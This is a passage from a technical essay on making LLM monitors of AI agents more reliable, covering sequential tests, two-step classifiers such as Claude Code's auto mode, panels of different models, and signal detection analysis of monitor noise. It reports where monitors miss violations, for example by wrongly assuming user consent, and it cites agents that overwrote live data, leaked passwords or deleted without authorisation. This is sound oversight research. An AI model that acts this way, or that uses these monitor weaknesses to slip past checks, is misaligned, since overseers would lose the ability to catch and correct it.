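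Wald's test is less exposed to this problem because its likelihood ratios are calibrated on labelled items, which shows how much evidence a flag provides. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), for example, three models debated each question for up to eight rounds. A judge model scored their agreement after each round, and Wald's test determined when to stop. Morandi first used 40 questions of each type to measure whether the judge's scores differed between useful and useless agreement.

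On grade-school mathematics, debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97.0% accuracy with about four calls, compared with 99.0% from 15 calls in five full rounds. On multiple-choice exam questions, the scores were almost the same whether the models had agreed on a right or a wrong answer. The likelihood ratios were therefore close to 1, the total barely changed, and 99.5% of debates ran to the limit, using 2.1 times the compute of five rounds. With a majority vote, the operator would not have seen this problem. If a monitor's test keeps running to its cap, the operator can conclude that its verdicts carry little information and stop collecting them.

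### Scores along a growing record

A monitor can also score an agent's record after each step while the agent is still working. These scores are not repeated verdicts on one item, because each is based on a longer record than the last, so a change in the score may reflect a new action as well as noise. Successive scores also depend on one another, because they are based on mostly the same record. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would count the same evidence several times.

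Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, solve this by estimating one likelihood ratio for the whole history of scores. They label a few hundred runs of an agent as successes or failures. For each step, they train a simple statistical model on part of this set to predict from all the scores so far whether the run will fail, and they convert its prediction into a likelihood ratio. On the other part, they record the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and they set the threshold from those maxima with the order-statistic procedure used for calibrating a single score. An alarm at any step counts as an alarm on the run, so the false positive limit covers runs of any length.

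They tested the method on six sets of questions with three agents. With false alarms limited to 40%, four methods gave these results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches.

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
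| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Ville's inequality guarantees the limit only for exact likelihood ratios. Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate theirs, which probably explains why the false alarms in the second row slightly exceeded 40%. Calibrating the threshold on successful runs made up for the error. On competition mathematics, stopping the runs that E-valuator flagged saved 16% of the tokens but lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%, since some of those runs would have succeeded. The other calibrated methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy.

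In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) question whether using the history of scores is worth the trouble. Their CRC Monitor (for "conformal risk control") raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a single threshold, ignoring all earlier scores. They set the threshold so that if k of n safe examples trigger an alarm, (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the false alarm limit. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping it within the limit for 95% of them. With 1,000 safe examples and a 1% limit, their method allows nine false alarms, while the stricter procedure allows four.

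*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for both systems at a 20% false alarm limit. The first two rows cover wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the last two cover harmful output.

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by E-valuator | Point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Point of alarm, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% |
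| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did as well as the full history on three of the four tests and usually gave an earlier alarm. On the fourth, E-valuator caught far more harmful conversations. The scores in that test came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, whereas the FineHarm scores came from a model trained for that task. The history seems to add more when the scores are weak. That would also explain why a calibrated threshold on raw scores did so badly on HotpotQA, where a general-purpose model stated its confidence in words. The difference in timing on the fourth test is hard to interpret because each system's average covers only the conversations it caught, and the extra ones that E-valuator caught may have turned harmful later.

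The two teams also disagree about limiting misses. Schirmer and colleagues also calibrate their threshold for misses, and write that sequential tests such as E-valuator can only control false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that E-valuator could control misses instead if the two classes were swapped. The main figures in both comparisons use false alarm limits of 20% or more, far above what an operator with rare violations could accept, and neither comparison shows which method would perform better at 1%.

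### A cheap check before a thorough one

The verdicts in a sequential test don't all have to take the same amount of compute. Claude Code's auto mode is a two-step test of this kind, in which a flag from the quick first call triggers a slower second call. Anthropic reports error rates after each step, and we can use them to calculate how strong the evidence is at each point where the test can end.

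| Verdicts | Share of violating actions | Share of benign actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 |
| Flag, then pass | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.3 |
| Flag, then flag | 83% | 0.4% | 207 |

The second call, which uses more compute, runs on only 8.5% of benign commands, so the average is 1.085 calls per benign command. It also needs less compute than it appears to, because both calls read the same text apart from the final instruction and the server can reuse most of the work from the first.

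This design raises an alarm only if both calls flag the action, so the second call cannot recover anything the first one misses. The first call caught 93.4% of the violating actions, which is the most the whole system could catch. The first call therefore has to err towards flagging. On synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, it missed only 1.8%, and the second call raised the total missed to 5.7%. In both tests, most of the misses came from the second call overruling the first. Anthropic examined the misses among real actions and found that the monitor had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history.

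An action that the monitor flags and then passes has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so it is about as likely to be a violation as an unchecked action. That ratio is based on only about five of the 52 violating actions, so it could easily be several times higher or lower. But if it is roughly right, auto mode allows these actions without evidence that they are innocent, which makes them the obvious candidates for a third check.

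A person could be the third check, though perhaps a poor one. In Anthropic's later test with 1,053 paid testers, the monitor let 116 of the planted dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. The testers were approving commands one after another and grew less careful as sessions got longer. A reviewer who saw only the disputed commands would probably do better.

### When another call is worth its cost

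*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives doctors a rule for when to order another test. It sets two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the limits, where its result could change the decision enough to justify its cost and risk.

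The same calculation works for a monitor. Let R be the cost of a miss and c the cost of one more call, both measured in false alarms. If the operator makes one more call and follows its verdict, the call is better than clearing the item when the probability of a violation is above

(c + f) / (dR + f)

and better than raising an alarm when it is below

(1 − f − c) / ((1 − d)R + 1 − f)

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a call costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm (five cents if each false alarm takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time). With the 70% monitor, another call is worth making on items whose probability of being bad is between 0.16% and 2.9%. Without another call, the operator would raise an alarm above 1%, so this range runs from about a sixth of the alarm threshold to about three times it.

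With one violation in 1,000 items, an unchecked item is below the lower limit, but calling the monitor can still be worthwhile. A single call would be useless, because a flag raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to only 0.7%, still short of 1%, and the operator would clear the item whatever the verdict. But two flags raise it to 4.7%. A plan to call once, call again only after a flag, and raise an alarm only if both calls flag is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.04%. Similarly, a plan to raise an alarm unless two calls in a row pass the item is worthwhile up to about 8%. An operator who looks only one call ahead will therefore stop too early. Wald's test avoids this because its limits apply to the whole sequence of calls.

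Calls can be expensive. With these error rates and R at 100, a further call is not worth making at any probability if it costs more than about 60% as much as a false alarm. METR's investigation of the agent swarm cost about $300 per transcript, and at such prices a second reading may not be the best use of the money. One alternative is to give the monitor more context. Anthropic mainly did this after the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic violations. It added information such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%.

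## The case for asking different monitors instead of the same one again

A second call to the same monitor can correct sampling noise but will usually repeat a stable error, which a different model may not share. This is a reason to send the next call to a different model, or at least to use a different prompt. The operator can then combine the verdicts as before, with a majority, a quorum or a calibrated threshold.

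### A test on coding agents

The most direct test is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). The company had 16 models read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions and rate the severity of any failure from 1 to 10. The sessions were real, but a language model had edited a failure into each one, such as a leaked password, an unauthorised deletion or an ignored instruction. Each model was told which of five kinds of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe it was meant to be. The reference scores came from a separate process in which several models were told about the planted failure, scored the record, and then reviewed and corrected the result. The researchers revised this process until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases.

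Averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated scores from one model. The strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained little from repeated calls, partly because their scores changed little from call to call. Smaller models gained more, but even for them, a second call to a different model was almost always better than a second call to the same one. The average of two cheap models often beat a single call to an expensive one.

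Two of the examples show when averaging works. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran the whole production system and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public.

| | Production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
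| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of the three models | 6.0 | 3.7 |

On the public token, the average of the three scores is 1.7 points from the reference, while the individual scores are off by 2.3 points on average. Averaging helps here because Gemini's score is too low and the other two are too high, so their errors partly cancel. On the production run, all three scores are too low, and their average is off by two points. That is the same as the average error of a single score, so asking three models didn't help.

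Models from the same developer often err in the same direction. Apollo Research measured how strongly models' errors, the differences between their scores and the reference, were correlated. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Claude models often identified a violation correctly and then discounted it, for instance because the work was internal. The best pairs and trios of monitors all combined models from different developers.

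For an operator who already uses the best model, combining models brought modest gains. The rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone to 0.91 with GPT-5.5 added and 0.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as well. The average error fell from 0.90 points for GPT-5.5, the best single model on that measure, to 0.82 for the best trio. These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same records they used to test them. The trio with the highest rank correlation costs $0.89 per record, about twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone.

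The design also favours mixed panels in two ways. First, several models produced the reference scores, so an average of several models may match them partly because it was made in a similar way. Apollo Research calls this circularity its most important caveat. Second, the average error includes a model's general strictness or leniency. If a model scores every record two points too high, adding a lenient model reduces the error, but repeating the call does not. An operator who calibrates the threshold on that model's own scores has already corrected for its strictness. On rank correlation, which uniform strictness does not affect, the gain was only 0.02.

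### Panels on other tasks

Peng and colleagues, who tested self-voting on RuVerBench, also compared the errors of three leading judges on that benchmark: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their errors overlapped by an average of 20.6% on coding records and 16.1% on research reports. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was more permissive on the research reports. The researchers conclude that each model's habits explain more of the errors than the difficulty of the items does.

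The 20.6% overlap is low but well above chance. This assumes that overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all errors that either makes. Two unrelated models that are each wrong on 13% of items, roughly the rate on the coding records, would then overlap by 7%. At the same error rate, an overlap of 20.6% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.24. These judges differ enough to correct one another fairly often, but their errors are not independent.

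Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared groups of three judges with single judges. Ten models, each with three prompts and four rating scales, rated how positive or how toxic sentences were. The study measured bias, the distance between a judge's average rating and the average human rating. Groups of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, had 37% less bias than the average single judge on sentiment and 35% less on toxicity. When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%, still larger than those from giving one model three prompts. Adding a second judge helped most, and adding judges beyond the third helped little.

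These percentages describe small amounts, since the average single judge's bias was only 0.07 points on sentiment and 0.16 on toxicity, on a seven-point scale. A calibrated threshold would again remove much of it. A yes-or-no task in the same study, in which the judges decided whether an answer was correct, is more informative for monitoring. On the 47 most ambiguous items, switching the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time, while changing the amount of detail in the prompt changed it 17.5% of the time. Using a different model therefore creates more chances to correct or introduce an error.

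Content moderation is even closer to monitoring. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested models on two policies of the image-sharing site Pinterest, using experts' labels as the correct answers. The table gives each model's rates in percentage points above or below those of a single trained human reviewer.

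| | Detection, policy A | False positives, policy A | Detection, policy B | False positives, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

On both policies, the majority had a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate than the average of the three models. But Gemini alone had the largest gap between the two rates, so the majority did not beat its best member on every measure. On policy A, Gemini catches nine more of every 100 violating items than the majority does, but also flags six more of every 100 benign ones. If one item in 1,000 is a violation, that is about 670 extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. At that rate, the majority is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 670 times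 as bad as a false alarm.

### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against panels. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Of the 1,000 pairs in the main test, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

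The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes in hand. Suppose n votes each have variance v, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

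m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, compared with nearly 2 for five judges. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to three independent votes.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot responses.

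| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on the first test and clearly beat it on the other three. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. In the main test, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because its errors largely duplicated those of Claude and GPT-4o. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

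The judges shared errors even when the sentences were fairly clear. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Rewording the prompt for all nine judges or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number at about 2.2, and having the judges reason first lowered it to 1.94.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the accuracy that such a panel can reach. In their model, each judge's errors depend partly on a difficulty that all the judges share and partly on chance. If a single judge errs at rate e, a panel of unlimited size still errs at rate

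Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each judge errs. The judges in the main test erred on 32.5% of pairs on average, and an error correlation of 0.391 corresponds to an r of about 0.59. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 28%, and the actual panel of nine erred on 28.0%. The close match is partly luck, since the formula assumes two possible answers and the test had three. Still, it suggests that nine judges had already gained almost everything that a larger panel of similar judges could offer.

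### The average judge and the best judge

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing the panel with different baselines. In the main test of *Nine Judges*, the average judge was right on 67.5% of pairs. The panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points and the best judge by 0.2. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured their reductions against the average judge. An operator who doesn't know which model is best can expect a panel to do better than a model picked at random. An operator with enough labelled items to find the best model can often do as well as a panel by using that model alone. On *HALLMARK*, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 beat a majority vote of twelve models.

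However, the best model on one task may not be the best on another. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, although the two tests ask the same kind of question. In the sentiment ratings of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, five different models came first under different prompts and scales. An operator who chooses a single model based on a few dozen labelled violations could easily choose the wrong one, and using a panel limits the effect of that mistake.

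Kohli also called each model once at temperature zero and did not compare the panel with repeated calls to one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) made that comparison on reasoning problems. The table applies the formula for effective votes to the error correlations from that paper.

| Source of the votes | Error correlation | Three votes are worth | Nine votes are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
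| One model, called repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Different models, same family | 0.52 | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Different models, different families | 0.47 | 1.55 | 1.89 | 2.13 |

On these figures, three models from different families are more useful than any number of calls to one model. For judges, the correlation between repeated calls may be even higher, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured it at 0.66 to 0.97. *Nine Judges* is therefore a reason to consider calling one good monitor once instead of assembling a panel, but not a reason to call that monitor nine times.

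A panel with few effective votes can also beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions at Amazon. The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority matched the final labels on 95.0% of items, more than any single judge did. The labels favour the panel, though, because when the majority agreed with the original label, as it did on 89% of items, the researchers accepted that label without having an expert check each one. An expert who reviewed 400 of these labels overturned 3%.

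Whether a second monitor improves on the best one depends on its accuracy as well as its correlation. Suppose an operator averages two monitors' scores after correcting each for general strictness. If the second monitor's errors are r times as large as the first's (in standard deviations), and the errors have correlation ρ, the average is better than the first monitor alone when

r² + 2ρr < 3

If two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, an equal-weight average of their scores beats the first monitor alone as long as the second's errors are less than 38% larger than the first's. That limit falls to 12% at a correlation of 0.78, the highest that Apollo Research found. This helps to explain why combining three leading models from different developers worked better than using the best of them alone, while the panel in *Nine Judges*, which gave weaker models an equal vote, mostly did not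 improve on its best member.

The studies also combined judgments differently. Apollo Research averaged scores, while Kohli counted votes. If three monitors score an item 9, 4 and 4, and the threshold for flagging is 5, a majority vote passes the item but the average of 5.7 flags it. The tasks differed too. Judges can each overlook different evidence in a coding record tens of thousands of tokens long, which may be why the error correlation appears lower on RuVerBench than on pairs of sentences. Kohli accepts that the correlation could be different for code review. It could also rise as models improve, since Apollo Research found that better models agreed with one another more, even across developers.

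### Finding a monitor that errs differently

Choosing monitors from different developers does not reliably produce different errors. In *Nine Judges*, the correlation between judges' errors was only 0.05 higher within model families than across them. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from mixing families. A second copy of the same model, trained from a different random starting point, added only 0.11 effective votes.

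An operator therefore has to measure how correlated the monitors' errors are on labelled items. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items. It is easy to find 200 benign items, so the operator can learn whether two monitors raise the same false alarms. Learning whether they miss the same violations is much harder when violations are rare. The most accurate monitors also may not form the best panel. Turkmen and colleagues prove that they would if errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model that fails on different items can be the better addition.

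A different prompt is easier to arrange than a different model, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared running twelve prompts, written to find different kinds of fault, with running the best single prompt twelve times. The varied prompts gave higher balanced accuracy, even though the researchers chose the most favourable threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt, so the gain depended on making separate calls. In *SynthAVE*, however, three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, and one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

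Just rewording the prompt probably helps less. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found that combining judgments from five wordings of the same prompt was more reliable than combining models. But they did not compare this with repeating one prompt five times, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repetition. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt already agreed with the consensus of the five versions 94.7% of the time, which leaves few verdicts for rewording to change.

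The second opinion can come from something other than a language model. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing a randomly chosen vote raised accuracy by 1.8 points but did not measurably change the effective number of votes. When the test result always replaced a vote on the majority side, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. Replacing one vote can change only decisions that split four to three, which were 16% of the total, so an average over all items hid most of the benefit. An operator should therefore check both a new monitor's correlation with the others and its effect on the final decisions.

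The test results alone were right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel that included them. The comparison favors the tests, because the full set of tests also defined which programs were correct. But a monitor could use a similar check for some violations. For example, a program can check the server's records to see whether an agent deleted a remote branch, and it will not misread the transcript the way the models do.

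## How much of a monitor's error is random

The five approaches differ in large part because they are based on different assumptions about how much of a monitor's error changes from call to call. Condorcet's theorem and Wald's test treat all of the error as sampling noise, while the case for asking different monitors depends on a single monitor repeating some of its errors. An operator can measure the random and repeated parts with methods that perception researchers developed for human observers.

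### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory, and researchers tested it on people listening for tones in noise. It assumes that each look at a stimulus gives the observer a noisy impression, which a single number can represent, and that the observer reports a signal if the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Under this theory, each call to a monitor gives it a noisy impression of how suspicious the item is, and the monitor flags the item if that impression exceeds its criterion.

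The theory separates two quantities that affect both error rates. The first, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of violating and benign items, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The second, c, is how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a stricter standard of proof means a higher c. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, both quantities follow from the error rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, gives the formulas:

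d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate))

z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The table applies the formulas to monitors from earlier examples.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% monitor | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
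| The cautious monitor | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| The cautious monitor, more suspicious prompt | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, first call | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, both calls | 83% | 0.4% | 3.61 | 0.85 |

A flag from the cautious monitor is stronger evidence than a flag from the 70% monitor because the cautious monitor has a higher criterion, even though it is slightly worse at telling the two classes apart. The more suspicious prompt mostly lowers the criterion, as expected from a change in instructions. In auto mode, the second call made the system stricter and also raised d′ by about 0.7, although that estimate is based on only 52 violating actions.

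*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where only the criterion moved. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements, and the models were always shown the evidence of the fault. The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about its own checking. The models rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when the assistant gave no such account and 60% when it gave a detailed one, but they caught at least 99% of the faulty ones either way. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and c from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The small rise in d′ means little because, with so few misses, it depends on a handful of verdicts. An operator who saw only the drop in accuracy might have replaced the monitor, when removing the assistant's account or adjusting the threshold would have been enough.

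More calls to the monitor can raise d′ only by reducing noise, so the next step is to separate the noise that averaging removes from the noise that remains.

### The item's share of the noise

Suppose the average impression is 0 for benign items and D for violating ones. Each item adds an amount of its own that stays the same on every call, with variance S. An unusual but authorised deletion, for example, may look suspicious on every reading. Each call then adds a fresh random amount, with variance E. For a single call,

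d′₁ = D / √(S + E)

If the operator averages the impressions from n calls, the random amounts partly cancel and their variance falls to E/n. The item's own amount is the same in every call, so its variance stays at S:

d′ₙ = D / √(S + E/n)

Let ρ be the item's share of the noise variance, S/(S + E). Dividing the second formula by the first gives

d′ₙ = d′₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The factor after d′₁ is the square root of the effective number of votes, and ρ is the correlation between two impressions of the same item. When ρ is 0, the factor is √n, so four calls double d′ and nine triple it. When ρ is above 0, the factor cannot exceed 1/√ρ. The next table shows the factor for several values of ρ. Its last two columns show how many violations the 70% monitor would catch with false positives held at 1%, compared with 30% for a single call.

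| ρ | Factor, 3 calls | Factor, 5 calls | Factor, 9 calls | Ceiling | Detection, 5 calls | Detection, unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 3.00 | none | 96% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 33% | 34% |

At a ρ of 0.6, unlimited calls raise d′ by only 29%, and five calls provide most of that gain. With five calls, a monitor misses 4% of violations if its errors are entirely random (ρ = 0), but a quarter of them if its errors are 80% random (ρ = 0.2).

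The detection figures assume that the curves for violating and benign items are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-width assumption on three small models that answered factual questions 168,000 times. The measure of evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer, and it was more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. Nobody knows whether violating and benign items differ in the same way. If the benign curve were 0.6 times as wide as the violating one, the 70% monitor would catch 46% of violations at the 1% limit with one call, instead of 30%. d′ is therefore safer for comparing conditions than for predicting error rates far from the ones measured.

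The table also assumes that the operator averages the monitor's impressions, for example as severity scores. *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall) distinguishes this from combining yes-or-no decisions made after each look, which performs worse when false alarms count as well as detections. For the 70% monitor with ρ at 0, a majority vote of five calls has a d′ of 3.37, while the average of five impressions has a d′ of 4.04. Five votes are therefore worth about three and a half averaged impressions. The gap shrinks with more calls, because the vote share eventually ranks the items of both classes in the same order as the average impression does. Votes and averages therefore have the same ceiling if the operator can choose the threshold.

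### Repeated looks at the same stimulus

Swets, Shipley and colleagues tested these predictions on people in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, using experiments published in full in 1959. Listeners heard a background of white noise several times and decided whether it contained a tone. In one condition, the noise was different each time, and the listeners' d′ grew with the square root of the number of looks, as the theory predicts for a ρ of 0. In the other, the researchers replayed the same noise, so only the noise inside the listener could change. Comparing the two conditions, they estimated that internal noise was about as large as external noise, at two very different volumes. That corresponds to a ρ of 0.5, which means repeated looks can multiply d′ by at most 1.41. Green and Swets cover this research in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

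Calling a monitor again on the same transcript resembles the second condition, because the text does not change. Using many of an agent's transcripts to judge whether it is untrustworthy is closer to the first condition, because each transcript brings new noise. Calling the monitor once on each of ten transcripts should then be more informative than calling it ten times on one, provided the agent misbehaves often enough for violations to appear in several of the ten.

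### The double-pass method

Replaying a stimulus also gives a way to estimate ρ. Burgess and Colborne introduced the standard procedure, the double-pass method, in 1988.

1. Show the observer a series of stimuli, some with a signal and some without, and record each response.
2. Show exactly the same stimuli again, without telling the observer.
3. Calculate how often the responses were correct and how often the observer gave the same response both times.
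4. Find the d′ and the ratio of internal to external noise that would produce both figures.

Accuracy alone cannot separate the two kinds of noise, because both lower it. Repeating the same trials can separate them, because internal noise makes the observer's answers inconsistent between passes, while external noise has the same effect on both. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015) used this method in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* with people who looked for black and white spots in visual noise. In each block, they repeated trials 101 to 150 as trials 151 to 200.

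Human observers are quite inconsistent. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, report that Burgess and Colborne found internal noise 0.75 times as large as external noise, and that a later review of many tasks found an average ratio of 1.35. If external noise stands for the effect of the item, ρ is 1/(1 + ratio²), or 0.64 for the first figure and 0.35 for the second. Repeated looks could then raise d′ to at most 1.25 and 1.68 times its single-look value, respectively.

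The same calculation for a monitor requires two calls on each labelled item. If the 70% monitor had a ρ of 0.6, both calls would flag 57% of violating items and 3.9% of benign ones. These figures would be 49% and 1% if all the noise were random, and 70% and 10% if none of it were.

The correlation between verdicts is smaller than ρ, the correlation between impressions, because turning each impression into yes or no discards some of the information the two calls share. In this example, ρ is 0.6, but the verdicts have a correlation of 0.39 on violating items and 0.32 on benign ones. An operator who used 0.39 as ρ in the formula for d′ would calculate a ceiling of 1.60 instead of 1.29 and expect too much from further calls.

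Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, sets out the double-pass method's strongest assumption, that one late source of added noise can stand in for all the noise inside the observer. In a monitor that reasons in writing, noise enters at every token. The double-pass estimate can still summarise such a monitor's behaviour, but a method with fewer assumptions would be more reliable.

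### Two calls on each labelled item

Liu provides such a method in *Two Calls, Two Moments*. It uses the same data but assumes nothing about impressions or normal curves. Let q again be the probability that one call is right about a particular item. The method needs the average of q over all items, a, which is the accuracy of a single call, and the average of q², b. These are the first and second moments of the title. Two independent calls on one item are both right with probability q², so b is the share of items on which both calls are right. The correlation between correct verdicts on the same item is

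r = (b − a²) / (a(1 − a))

It is 0 when every item has the same q, and 1 when the monitor is always right on some items and always wrong on the others.

A majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so its accuracy also depends on the average of q³, which pairs of calls do not reveal. But a and b leave that average only limited room. Liu proves that, compared with a single call, three votes change accuracy by at least

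a(1 − a)(1 − r) × (2a(1 − r) − 1)

and at most

a(1 − a)(1 − r) × (2a + 2r(1 − a) − 1)

For a monitor that is right 70% of the time and has an r of 0.4, the change is between −2 and +8 percentage points. The two limits are never more than 12.5 points apart. Predictions for very large numbers of votes can be much less certain, because they depend on how many items have a q just above or just below one half.

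The lower limit gives a simple test of whether three votes are more accurate than one. The third call affects the majority only when the first two disagree. Choosing one of those two at random would be right half the time, so voting helps if the third call is right more than half the time on such items. Liu shows that this is certain when pairs of calls with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. In other words, three votes are sure to help if, after a wrong call, a second call on the same item is right more than half the time.

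Liu tried this on two yes-or-no tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and in QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. Two settings chosen in advance each passed the test on 6,144 fresh draws.

| | QQP, longer questions, Llama 3.1-8B | QNLI, random choice of prompt, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls right | 46.7% | 59.7% |
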